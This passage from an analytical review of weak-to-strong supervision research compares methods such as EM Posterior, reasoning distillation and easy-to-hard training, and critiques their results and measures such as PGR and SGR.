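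The method would then depend on how well the classifier transfers from those questions to harder ones. The paper describes this transfer optimistically, but its results are mixed. After training on ARC, the classifier ranked known questions above unknown ones 89% of the time on SciQ, 80% on CosmosQA, and 48% on GSM8K's word problems, which is slightly worse than guessing. The experiments used only one student size, so they don't show whether larger models judge their own knowledge better. *Trust Functions* (June 2026) has the same aim of learning when to trust the weak supervisor.

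### An automated search for better methods

In 2026 Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents search for methods to improve weak supervision. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models is wide, the supervisor does better than chance, and each training run takes less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Half the test data came from the same datasets as the training data, and half came from different benchmarks.

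For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing approaches: training on all weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing labels from the student without a supervisor, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best PGR they reached was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each from a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. They proposed methods, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings. The true labels stayed on a separate server, which returned a PGR for each set of predictions as often as the agents asked. After five days, or 800 cumulative agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000. Agents without separate starting points soon converged on similar ideas but reached almost three times the human result, according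 to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

The agents could invent new methods and had many more working hours than the two human researchers, who tuned methods from earlier papers, so the difference in results doesn't only reflect who did the research. The comparison does show how much a method could improve on the standard approaches for this pair of models. Plain training left most of the gap open on these chat preferences, which limits EleutherAI's suggestion that it may already bring out nearly all that a student knows. That suggestion may still hold for familiar classification tasks.

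One discovered method, which Wen and colleagues call EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It treats the true label as unknown and estimates it from two imperfect witnesses, the supervisor and the untrained student:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, using several prompt wordings and both orders of the answers. Each time, record how strongly it favours one answer.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of items, given its confidence, the student's preference, the stability of that preference across prompts, and whether the two models agree. This step uses no true labels.
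3. Combine the student's preference with the weak label by Bayes' rule to get a new label.
4. Train the student on the new labels, use its improved predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's errors, and compute the labels again. Do this twice.

Suppose the student's preference implies an 80% chance that answer A is better, and the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such items, the probability that A is better is

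(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The new label therefore favours A, against the supervisor. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would be 0.31 and the label would favour B. If the student started at 50%, a supervisor that is right 60% of the time would leave A at 0.40, which restates the weak label. The method can correct a label only if the untrained student already makes useful predictions.

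Another method the agents found resembles an idea that had failed for EleutherAI. It scores each weak label by how well a logistic regression on the student's activations predicts it and by whether similar items have the same label, then trains on the best-scoring half of the data. It reached 0.75. EleutherAI had dropped only the worst 10% and used other tasks and models, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they illustrate how little a result in one setting implies about another.

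### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best ideas on mathematics and code, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, and Qwen3 4B is much weaker at judging code than at judging mathematics.

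To test at production scale, the researchers applied EM Posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' "most effective" method, but the technical report identifies the method as EM Posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 is well below the top score of 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show how the top-scoring method would perform on Sonnet 4.

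### Selecting methods by their test score

As with early stopping on true labels, using a test score to guide a search overstates how good the winning method is, because the search tends to select methods that happened to do well on those particular items. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited queries in effect turned their test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to compare versions before the final test. Limiting queries helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

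If 150 methods were equally good and each PGR had a standard error of 0.05, luck would make the best one appear about 0.13 better than it was. With 1,000 methods, the excess would be about 0.16. Both are far too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. But these estimates assume independent attempts, and they understate the effect of luck because the agents built each attempt on earlier winners, so lucky choices could accumulate.

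A search can also find a method that exploits something real about one pair of models or one dataset but absent elsewhere. Additional test items would expose lucky scores but not this problem, because the method does work in that setting. Only new tasks and new models can reveal it. The mathematics and code tests partly cover new tasks, but they used the same two models, so they provide no evidence about model size.

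A follow-up study had more success with transfer between sizes, on a problem without a weak supervisor. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in open-weight models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and a separate benchmark hidden from them helped to choose the method for further tests. The benefits persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also note that the top score among roughly 150 methods is biased upwards. Their results suggest that the breadth of the benchmarks used in the search affects whether the resulting method transfers, although a factor of 4.7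 is a modest change in scale.

### Poor elicitation, or a method fitted to one pair?

Wen and colleagues suspect that the trial on Sonnet 4 failed because they elicited the model's preferences poorly. They asked it to choose between A and B in a single token, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They did not try letting the model reason before choosing, or comparing the probabilities it gives to the full answers. The worked example supports weak preferences as the immediate cause, because without informative preferences from the student, EM Posterior falls back on the weak labels and should perform about as well as plain training.

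Even on that account, the method is fitted to its original setting. Single-token preferences happened to be informative for Qwen3 4B on public chat data, and the agents' search favored methods that used them. The researchers write that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the models and data on which they arose. The other transferred idea's failure on code fits this pattern, even though the model had not changed. Poor elicitation and fit to the original setting are therefore compatible explanations, and they differ mainly in what they predict about a better prompt. If poor elicitation was the only obstacle, a richer way of asking for preferences should restore most of the gain on Sonnet 4. Nobody has published that test, so for now the method's known dependence on one model's behaviour is the safer basis for predicting how it will work on another.

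The trial also can't isolate the effect of size, since the model, the data and the training infrastructure all changed together. Running EM Posterior on Qwen3 8B and 14B, with the same supervisor and the same chat preferences, would isolate it better. The researchers would need to report how informative each model's untrained preferences were alongside its PGR. If PGR fell although those preferences remained informative, poor elicitation would no longer explain the failure. Size may also affect which methods a search finds. Approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed for the agents, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the limited ability of small models. A search on a 4B student may therefore discard methods that would work on a larger one.

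## Does the effect extend beyond choosing between given answers?

The effect extends to written solutions, but copying all of a weak model's solutions works poorly when most of them are wrong. Better methods discard many of the solutions or use the weak model for something other than producing solutions to copy. Several also use correct answers at some stage, and people supervising a system beyond their own ability would not have those answers.

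### Why written solutions are a harder test

In a classification experiment, the student learns one yes-or-no label for each item. To learn to solve problems, it has to imitate whole solutions token by token, and training rewards it equally for copying wrong and correct steps. Even a solution with the right final answer can contain wrong steps. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) filtered solutions to arithmetic word problems written by a small model, Gemma 2B, then had GPT-4o check a sample of those that passed. The final answer was right in 88% of the solutions that passed, but only 73% of the sample had no error in any step.

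The supervisor is also wrong more often. Guessing correctly answers half of all balanced yes-or-no questions but almost no word problems, so a weak supervisor can easily get three-quarters of the word problems wrong.

Written solutions also lack a simple confidence score. A classifier gives a probability of "yes", and both soft labels and the log-confidence loss depend on that number. A language model gives a probability to each token of a solution, but the product of these probabilities depends on the solution's length and wording as well as its correctness. Yang and colleagues consider the log-confidence loss unsuited to open-ended answers, so they looked for a replacement.

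### Plain imitation and a two-stage remedy

Yang and colleagues used Llama 2 70B as the student, with Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B as supervisors. They trained each supervisor on 7,000 problems with correct solutions, taken from GSM8K and a similar collection. The supervisor then solved another 7,000 problems for the student. In plain imitation, the student trains on all of those solutions. The remedy has two stages, one to filter the solutions and one to learn from the supervisor's mistakes:

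1. The student solves each training problem with four of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt as examples.
2. The researchers keep only the problems on which the student and the supervisor reach the same final answer, since two different models are more likely to agree on a right answer than on the same wrong one. They train copies of the student on the supervisor's solutions, the student's own solutions, or both. On GSM8K they then repeat the filtering and training once, with solutions from the new copies.
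3. In the second stage, the copy trained on both kinds of solution answers each problem ten times. If at least six attempts reach the same final answer, the researchers treat it as correct.
4. They pair a solution that reaches this answer with one that doesn't, and train the model to prefer the first. One member of each pair always comes from the supervisor.

In one example, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor left out the doubling and answered 15, while the student's attempts reached 25. The supervisor's solution became the rejected one in the pair.

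For the last step, the researchers tried two algorithms, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a variant called ORPO. Both raise the probability of the preferred solution relative to the rejected one. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent, and the last column shows the better of the two algorithms' results. The strong ceiling, calculated from the paper's PGRs, is about 72%.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student, plain imitation | Student, first stage | Student, second stage |
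|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 25.2 | 29.0 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.8 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 68.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 61.3 | 68.4 | 72.2 |

Plain imitation beat all three supervisors but recovered only 8% to 22% of the gap. Llama 2 70B solved 18% of the problems when told only to think step by step. It solved 29% after training on all 7,000 of Gemma's solutions, but 56% when it was instead given four of Gemma's unchecked solutions in the prompt. Four examples were enough to show it what to do, and training on thousands also taught it Gemma's mistakes.

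With Gemma as supervisor, the first stage therefore only restored what a prompt could already achieve. Prompting with four more carefully chosen examples raised the score to 64%, about the same as after the second stage, but good examples are hard to choose without knowing the true answers. Most of the method's advantage over plain imitation seems to come from preserving abilities the student already had.

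The supervisor's mistakes did help somewhat, however. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, the second stage with DPO added 3.6 points. When the researchers took both members of each pair from the student's own attempts, the score fell by 0.2 points.

The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, are less informative. After plain imitation of Gemma, the student scored 10.0% to Gemma's 11.6%, a difference of only eight of the 500 test problems. Even training on correct solutions brought the student to only about 18%, so the gap was too narrow for a precise comparison. With ORPO, the full method reached 15% to 17%.

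The GSM8K pattern holds for three supervisors but only one student. In preliminary tests with Llama 3 70B, Yang and colleagues found that examples in the prompt brought out most of its ability on GSM8K and MATH, and that further training helped little or did harm. They therefore switched to OlympicArena, a newer and harder collection, with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B as supervisor. The supervisor scored 11.8%, while the student scored 12.5% with plain imitation and 15.7% with the full method. The full method beat plain imitation by ten questions out of 313, so this is weak evidence that it works for a newer model.

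### Long chains of reasoning

Later experiments had more success with plain imitation, using supervisors that had first learned to reason at length. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used supervisors from the Qwen2.5 family that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The supervisors wrote long solutions to MATH problems, and larger Qwen2.5 models without that training learned to imitate these solutions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in graduate-level science. The last three columns show the student after training on all the supervisor's solutions, only those with correct answers, or only those with wrong answers.

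| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Untrained student | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B → 7B (mathematics version) | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 7B → 14B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 14B → 32B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

At all three sizes, imitation improved the student by at least 13 points over its untrained score, whichever set of solutions it trained on. Students outperformed their supervisors less consistently, since the 14B student trained on all the solutions only matched its supervisor. The table can't show how the effect changes with size, because larger students also had larger supervisors and the 7B model is a version specialised in mathematics.

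The students gained almost as much from wrong solutions as from the full set, so they probably learned mainly to work through a problem in many steps. Another comparison supports this. The 7B student scored 71.2% on MATH after imitating the 1.5B reasoning model, but only 67.2% after imitating a 32B model without the reinforcement learning, even though the 32B model was more accurate on several benchmarks. If the students could already do most of the individual steps, their untrained scores understated their ability, much as Llama 2's did without examples in the prompt.

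A supervisor can still be too weak to improve the student. When the 7B student imitated all the solutions of a 0.5B model, its MATH score fell from 60.2% to 52.0%. The supervisor scored 32.2%, and Yuan and colleagues use the student's score after reinforcement learning, 80.2%, as the ceiling. By their formula, which has the same form as PGR, the student recovered 41% of the gap even though training lowered its score by 8 points.

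Like PGR, the measure is misleading when the supervisor scores above the ceiling. On a competition set of 40 problems, the 7B supervisor scored above the ceiling and its 14B student scored below both, yet the calculated recovery was 150%. Partly because of this value, the pair's average recovery over the five benchmarks is 53%, although the student's average accuracy was slightly below its supervisor's.

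The paper's best-known figure, 94% recovery on MATH with the 1.5B supervisor, comes from training only on correct solutions. Training on all the solutions gave 58%. The researchers needed the true answers to select the correct solutions, although a reward model trained on easier problems might do part of the selection. The supervisors' earlier reinforcement learning had also used true answers. Yuan and colleagues followed the supervisors' developers in choosing training problems, so the supervisors may already have trained on the problems they later solved for the students. The original weak-to-strong design prevents this overlap by splitting the data between supervisor and student.

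### What failed attempts can teach an agent

A language model acting as an agent takes a series of actions, such as opening a drawer or clicking a link, and observes the result of each. The record of one attempt is called a trajectory. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger model on a weaker model's successful and failed trajectories.

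They first trained the weak model on expert demonstrations, then had it attempt each task many times, with the environment scoring every attempt. They merged the attempts into a tree, where attempts share a branch as long as they take the same actions in similar situations. For example, the model might pick up a cup in two attempts to heat it, then succeed in one by going to the microwave and fail in the other by going to the fridge. The tree splits at the step that decided the outcome, and the stronger model learns by DPO to prefer the better continuation from there. If the two attempts were unrelated, they would differ in many more ways, and the cause of the failure would be harder to identify. In another version, a search algorithm finds a high-scoring path through the tree, and the stronger model imitates it.

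Ye and colleagues report that the resulting model can outperform the same strong model trained on expert demonstrations. However, the environment determines which attempts succeeded, so the weak model supplies attempts without having to judge them. The method suits tasks with an objective test of success, such as writing a program that must pass certain checks. The result does not show that a weak supervisor can train a stronger agent when nobody can reliably tell whether the task was done well.

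A weaker model's failures are most useful to a stronger model that is prone to similar ones. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) sorted models' mistakes on mathematics problems by type and found that the most common types had similar relative frequencies in small and large models of the same family. This held for Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and for a range of Llama models. The researchers then put critiques of the small models' mistakes into the larger models' prompts. Accuracy on MATH was 59.2% for Qwen2.5 32B and 84.0% for the 72B model, compared with 55.3% and 80.5% when the prompt contained five fixed examples of correct solutions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, so the improvement did not come from the small models alone.

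If two models from one family make the same types of mistake, they might agree on the same wrong answer, which could be a problem for filters that rely on agreement. The GSM8K experiment by Yang and colleagues shows no sign of this. When Llama 2 70B agreed with Llama 2 7B, the answer was right 90% of the time, compared with 88% when it agreed with Gemma and 92% when it agreed with Mistral. Two models can make the same types of mistake on different questions.

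### The difference between two weak models

In Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, the weak models write no solutions for the student to copy. The student writes its own, and at each token the researchers compare how two weak models, one better than the other, would have continued. They combine this comparison with the student's original probabilities to form an artificial teacher:

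teacher's probability of a token ∝ student's original probability × (better weak model's probability / worse weak model's probability)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the comparison counts, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.6, the better weak model 0.5 and the worse one 0.2. With α = 1, the right token gets 0.6 × 0.5/0.2 = 1.5 and the wrong one 0.4 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.25, so the artificial teacher's probability for the right token is 1.5/1.75, or 0.86. This is higher than the student's because the better weak model gives that token a higher probability than the worse one does, whereas copying the better weak model would have lowered the student's probability to 0.5.

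Weak labels include the supervisor's mistakes. In this method, errors that both weak models make to the same degree cancel out, and only the improvement from one model to the other affects the teacher. If the two models gave identical probabilities, the teacher would equal the original student, which would have nothing to learn. The method assumes that the changes that make a poor model mediocre would also improve a good one.

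The student was Qwen3 8B, with Qwen3 4B as the better weak model and Qwen3 0.6B as the worse one. The student's average accuracy on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0% to 23.0%. The 4B model scored 14.9% and the 0.6B model 1.7%. When the researchers replaced the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one, the student gained 4.7 points instead of 6.0. Yu and colleagues suggest that a wider gap between the weak models gives a clearer signal, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend. On three programming benchmarks, the 4B and 0.6B pair raised the student's average by only 1.2 points.

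Nearly half of the 6-point gain came from one of the four competitions, where the score rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. The researchers also turned off Qwen3 8B's mode for reasoning at length before answering, so some of the improvement may be ability the model already had in that mode. Qwen's smaller models learned partly from larger ones, so the difference between the 4B and 0.6B models may also partly reflect the influence of a model stronger than the student. Repeating the experiment with Qwen3 14B and 32B as students, and with a model family whose sizes were trained separately, would address some of these doubts.

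The paper's largest gains come from a different pair, Qwen3 4B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. With this pair, the student reached 51.8%, compared with 46.5% when it learned directly from the trained 4B model. But the trained 4B model itself scored 48.8%, nearly three times the student's starting score, so it was a weak supervisor only in size. Its training had also used correct answers. A third version compares the 4B model's probabilities with a correct hint in its prompt and with a wrong one. This version also needs a reference solution, and it added 1.4 points.

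### Smaller teachers during pretraining

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* adds a weak model's predictions to pretraining. The student also learns from the actual next token in the text, so the experiment tests whether a weak model adds anything useful to good data. The table covers the six pairs in which the teacher was smaller than the student. It gives the percentage improvement over ordinary pretraining in predicting text like the training data, in predicting other kinds of text, and in accuracy on downstream tasks.

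| Teacher → student | Similar text | Other text | Downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B → 1.7B | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 0.7B → 3.8B | −1.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 1.7B → 3.8B | −0.3 | +2.7 | +0.1 |
| 0.7B → 8B | −3.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| 1.7B → 8B | −1.9 | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| 3.8B → 8B | −0.6 | +4.8 | +1.8 |

All six students became worse on text like the training data and better on other kinds of text. Both results hold across sizes more consistently than most in this field. With the same teacher, larger students worsened more on text like the training data, probably because they can learn more from the text itself and have less to gain from the teacher's poor predictions of it.

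The downstream gains are less certain. For each measure, the researchers tried six weights for the teacher's predictions and reported the best result, so luck could account for gains of a few tenths of a per cent. The lowest weight they tried, 0.2, worked best on familiar text in all six pairs, and the student would have done better on that kind of text with no teacher.

The improvement on unfamiliar text doesn't depend on the teacher being weaker. An 8B teacher trained on the same amount of text improved an 8B student by 7.1% on that measure, more than any smaller teacher did. One possible reason is that a teacher's probabilities indicate which other words were plausible, whereas the text contains only the word its author chose.

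### Several skills, and properties other than accuracy

Most experiments train a student on one task at a time. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained models of 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters on eight datasets at once, covering word problems, planning, fact-checking, and several kinds of science and common-sense questions. The next smaller model in the series supervised each student, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising the smallest. Each student's average score was higher than its supervisor's, and training on the eight datasets together worked about as well as training on each separately.

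The skills were largely independent. When Zhou and colleagues used a weaker supervisor to label one or two datasets, or removed those datasets altogether, performance on the others hardly changed. Supervising one skill well or badly therefore made little difference to the others. The eight datasets were chosen to cover different skills, and closely related skills might interact more.

Zhou and colleagues also tried relabelling the training data with the student's own predictions, which had given EleutherAI no consistent improvement. In their experiments, it made the next student worse at all three sizes. Mixing in weak labels helped, but did no better than using weak labels alone. They attribute this to overconfidence, as the student's labels repeat what it would already predict and omit some answers that only the supervisor had right. Their remedy uses a reward model to select weakly labelled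 items that are likely to be correct and unlike what the student would have written.

A supervisor may also need to pass on properties other than skill. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia models to test whether fairness, robustness and privacy carry over from a weak supervisor to its student. Fairness and robustness to altered or unfamiliar inputs carried over best when both models were trained to have the property, instead of relying on the supervisor's labels alone. Privacy did not carry over, probably because the student sees its own training records and can memorise them even if the supervisor's labels are careful.

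## Do models trained on easy examples solve hard ones?

Training on easy examples often helps a model with hard ones, but the benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows, and in some experiments the training doesn't help or even hurts. In studies of open-weight models, Hase and colleagues (2024) concluded that easy training data is nearly as good as hard data, but Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, concluded that training at one level of difficulty does little to improve performance at other levels. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the two groups rated difficulty, what kinds of model they trained and which baselines they used.

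### The case for easy data

Hase and colleagues worked mainly with the base model Llama 2 70B. They repeated parts of the work on the 7B and 13B versions, a chat version of the 70B model, Qwen-72B, and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Besides ARC, MMLU and GSM8K, they used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions that require the model to combine facts. Questions that need one or two facts count as easy, and those that need four or five count as hard.

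The table gives the supervision gap recovered (SGR) on hard questions when Llama 2 70B saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt.

| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 0.98 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
| ARC | Kind of thinking required | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
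| StrategyQA | Number of facts | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
| GSM8K | Number of steps | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

The paper's headline result is that every estimate lies between 0.7 and 1, but only the ARC estimate is precise. The other three datasets have between 333 and 603 hard questions each, and their intervals are wide. At the lower end, training on easy data has a modest benefit, or none on StrategyQA. At the upper end, it works better than training on hard data. The paper describes the results as statistically significant, although the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both .079, above the usual .05 threshold.

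Fine-tuning gave similar results. With QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory, SGR was again between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but lower on GSM8K. Training lasted only about 12 updates on 160 examples. In a separate comparison with training examples of mixed difficulty, Llama 2 70B scored 56.8% on the MMLU questions with ten examples in its prompt and 52.8% after fine-tuning on 160. A model can't learn much science from ten questions, so the examples probably brought out knowledge it already had. Hase and colleagues interpret their results the same way and don't claim that the models learned new skills.

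If the examples mostly bring out existing knowledge, they might do so just by showing the model the answer format. Hase and colleagues tested this by filling the prompt with trivial questions in the right format, such as which of four foods is usually yellow. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format was not all that mattered.

The test covered MMLU and StrategyQA but not GSM8K, where format may matter most. Eight solved examples raised Llama 2 70B's score on the full GSM8K from 4.8% to 56.2%, so the zero-shot prompt had badly understated its ability. Such a low baseline inflates SGR. Suppose a model solves 5% of the hard problems zero-shot, 20% after trivial examples, 24% after easy ones and 28% after hard ones. SGR is 19/23, or 0.83, but easy examples add only 4 points over trivial ones, while hard examples add 8.

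### Rating difficulty by which models fail

Kordi and colleagues took their difficulty ratings entirely from models. They collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that scored thousands of open models on the same benchmarks, and analysed them with item response theory (IRT), which testing agencies use to compare exam questions. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, both on the same scale:

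probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. A model with an ability of 3 has a 50% chance on that last question. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that best explain which models answered which questions correctly.

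This version has one parameter per question, so if every model has answered every question, it ranks the questions by how many models got them right. With thousands of models, this ranking is very stable. It hardly changed when Kordi and colleagues recalculated it from a random quarter of the models. They also tried versions with extra parameters, such as one for lucky guesses, but these sometimes rated easy questions as hard.

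They then sorted each dataset by difficulty and cut it into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every bin. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model for five passes through its bin in batches of eight, which gives the approximate step counts in the last column.

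| Dataset | Questions | Leaderboard models | Questions per bin | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 | 73 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 1,319 | 5,870 | 132 | 82 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,324 | 4,437 | 132 | 83 |
| MuSR (puzzles about long stories) | 756 | 4,433 | 76 | 47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 | 328 |
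| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 12,032 | 4,359 | 1,203 | 752 |

Improvements over the zero-shot score were largest when the training and test bins were close in difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B did well on easy questions after training on the easiest bin, but its results dropped quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. When the gap was wide enough, accuracy fell below the zero-shot score. This happened whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones.

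The Qwen models transferred moderately well between difficulty levels on GSM8K, but the Llama models mostly did not. On ARC, scores barely changed, whichever levels the researchers used for training and testing.

### Where the two designs differ

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of difficulty ratings | Six human measures, one based on models | Thousands of models |
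| Levels | Easy, medium, hard | Ten bins |
| Models | Mostly base models, 7B to 72B | Instruction-tuned models, 1B to 14B |
| Training | 8 or 10 examples in the prompt, or 160 for a classifier or QLoRA | 76 to 1,203 examples, all parameters |
| Result reported | SGR | Change from zero-shot score |
| Model trained at the test difficulty | Yes | No |

Kordi and colleagues place most emphasis on where the difficulty ratings come from. In their data, human measures of difficulty poorly predict which questions are hard for models. A third-grade question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving is in the hardest ARC bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B get it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams is in the easiest bin. Most rank correlations between IRT difficulty and human measures were below 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer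 length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8K. The choice of questions may explain some of the low correlations. For example, the MATH problems all have the dataset's highest difficulty rating, and correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range of difficulty.

If grade level is only weakly related to how hard a question is for a model, a set of third-grade questions contains many that are hard for a model. Hase and colleagues' easy training data may therefore have covered much the same range of difficulty for a model as their hard test data, which would make transfer look easier than it is.

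Human difficulty is more relevant to the problem that motivates this research, though. If training on questions that people find easy happens to prepare the model for questions that people can't label, that is a real advantage of human supervision. Model-based difficulty is more useful to a developer who already has correct labels and must choose which examples to train on.

The source of the ratings probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Hase and colleagues' seventh measure was also based on models. They rated each question by the probability that four other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters assigned to its correct answer, and SGR stayed high. But they compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, whereas ten bins allow a comparison between the easiest and hardest tenths.

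Rating questions by models' failures could alone also produce some of the observed pattern. Most models choose a wrong answer on the questions in the hardest bin. A model trained on these questions learns, among other things, to avoid its usual choice, which would lower its score on easy questions, where that choice is right. This might explain the harm on BIG-Bench Hard. Kordi and colleagues do not test this possibility, but they did check for wrong answer keys. They found five mislabelled questions in the hardest GSM8K bin, less than 4% of the bin.

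The type of model probably matters as much as the ratings. A base model often scores poorly until examples show it what to do, so easy examples can bring out a lot of ability it already has. An instruction-tuned model has already had that training, so its zero-shot score is closer to its real ability, and further fine-tuning can make it worse at what it does well.

Kordi and colleagues found direct evidence of such damage. When they fine-tuned models on MATH's own answers or solutions, every model got significantly worse. They therefore replaced most of the solutions with correct ones written by Qwen2.5 14B or Llama 3.1 8B, to match the style of each model family. The style of a training solution can thus lower a model's score regardless of the problem's difficulty. They describe this remedy only for MATH, so some of the losses on other datasets may have the same cause. They also limited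 answers to 256 tokens, which is short for a competition problem, so changes in answer length could have affected MATH scores too.

The training method may also affect transfer. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on easy instances of a task, such as plans with few steps, and tested them on harder ones. Every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used, improved performance on the hard instances. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studied mathematics and found that fine-tuning of Llemma 7B carried over poorly in both directions.

 

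Hase and colleagues' weakest fine-tuning result was also on a task where the model writes out its solution, GSM8K. Transfer may therefore be harder when a model writes out a solution than when it chooses between given answers.

The two studies also report different measures, and the same scores can look good on one and bad on the other. The table shows three invented cases, all scored on hard questions.

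| | Zero-shot | Trained on easy | Trained on hard | Change from zero-shot | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training helps a base model | 48% | 56% | 57% | +8 | 0.89 |
| An instruction-tuned model has little to gain | 80% | 80.8% | 81% | +0.8 | 0.80 |
| Any training does harm | 60% | 54% | 55% | −6 | 1.20 |

Only the first case shows useful transfer when measured by the change from zero-shot. When measured by SGR, easy data also recovers most of the benefit in the second case, although the benefit is tiny. SGR is meaningless in the third case, but the change from zero-shot is misleading there too, because it would suggest that easy-to-hard transfer failed when training on hard questions was nearly as harmful as training on easy ones.

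To tell these cases apart, a study needs a model trained at the same difficulty as the test. Kordi and colleagues leave those results out because each bin's training and test questions are the same. This avoids rewarding memorisation, but it also prevents anyone from calculating SGR from their results. They could have trained on half of each bin and tested on the other half, and MMLU-Pro, with about 1,200 questions per bin, is large enough for this. Without such a test, the neighbouring bin is the best substitute for the missing same-difficulty result. On MMLU-Pro, training on neighbouring bins helped and training on distant ones did not, so the failure there does depend on the gap in difficulty.

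### Did the models train for long enough?

An ARC bin provides only 117 questions and about 73 training steps if each batch has two examples on each of four GPUs, as the paper describes. But the paper also says that every job used eight GPUs, which at two examples each would double the batch size and leave about 37 steps.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* suggests that stopping training early can make it look as if the training did not generalise. The researchers trained base models on long solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through 20,480 examples, or 80 steps, Qwen3 14B had improved much at mathematics but little at coding and science, and it had become worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, its scores on several of these other tasks recovered and ended above those of the base model.

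The two studies train for similar numbers of steps, but the reasoning study uses far more training. Each of its steps used 256 examples, so the model had seen 20,480 by step 80. A model trained on an ARC bin sees 585, counting repeats, at one-tenth the learning rate. However, five passes through a small set may be better than one pass through a larger one. When the reasoning study held the number of steps and the batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on graduate-level science, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

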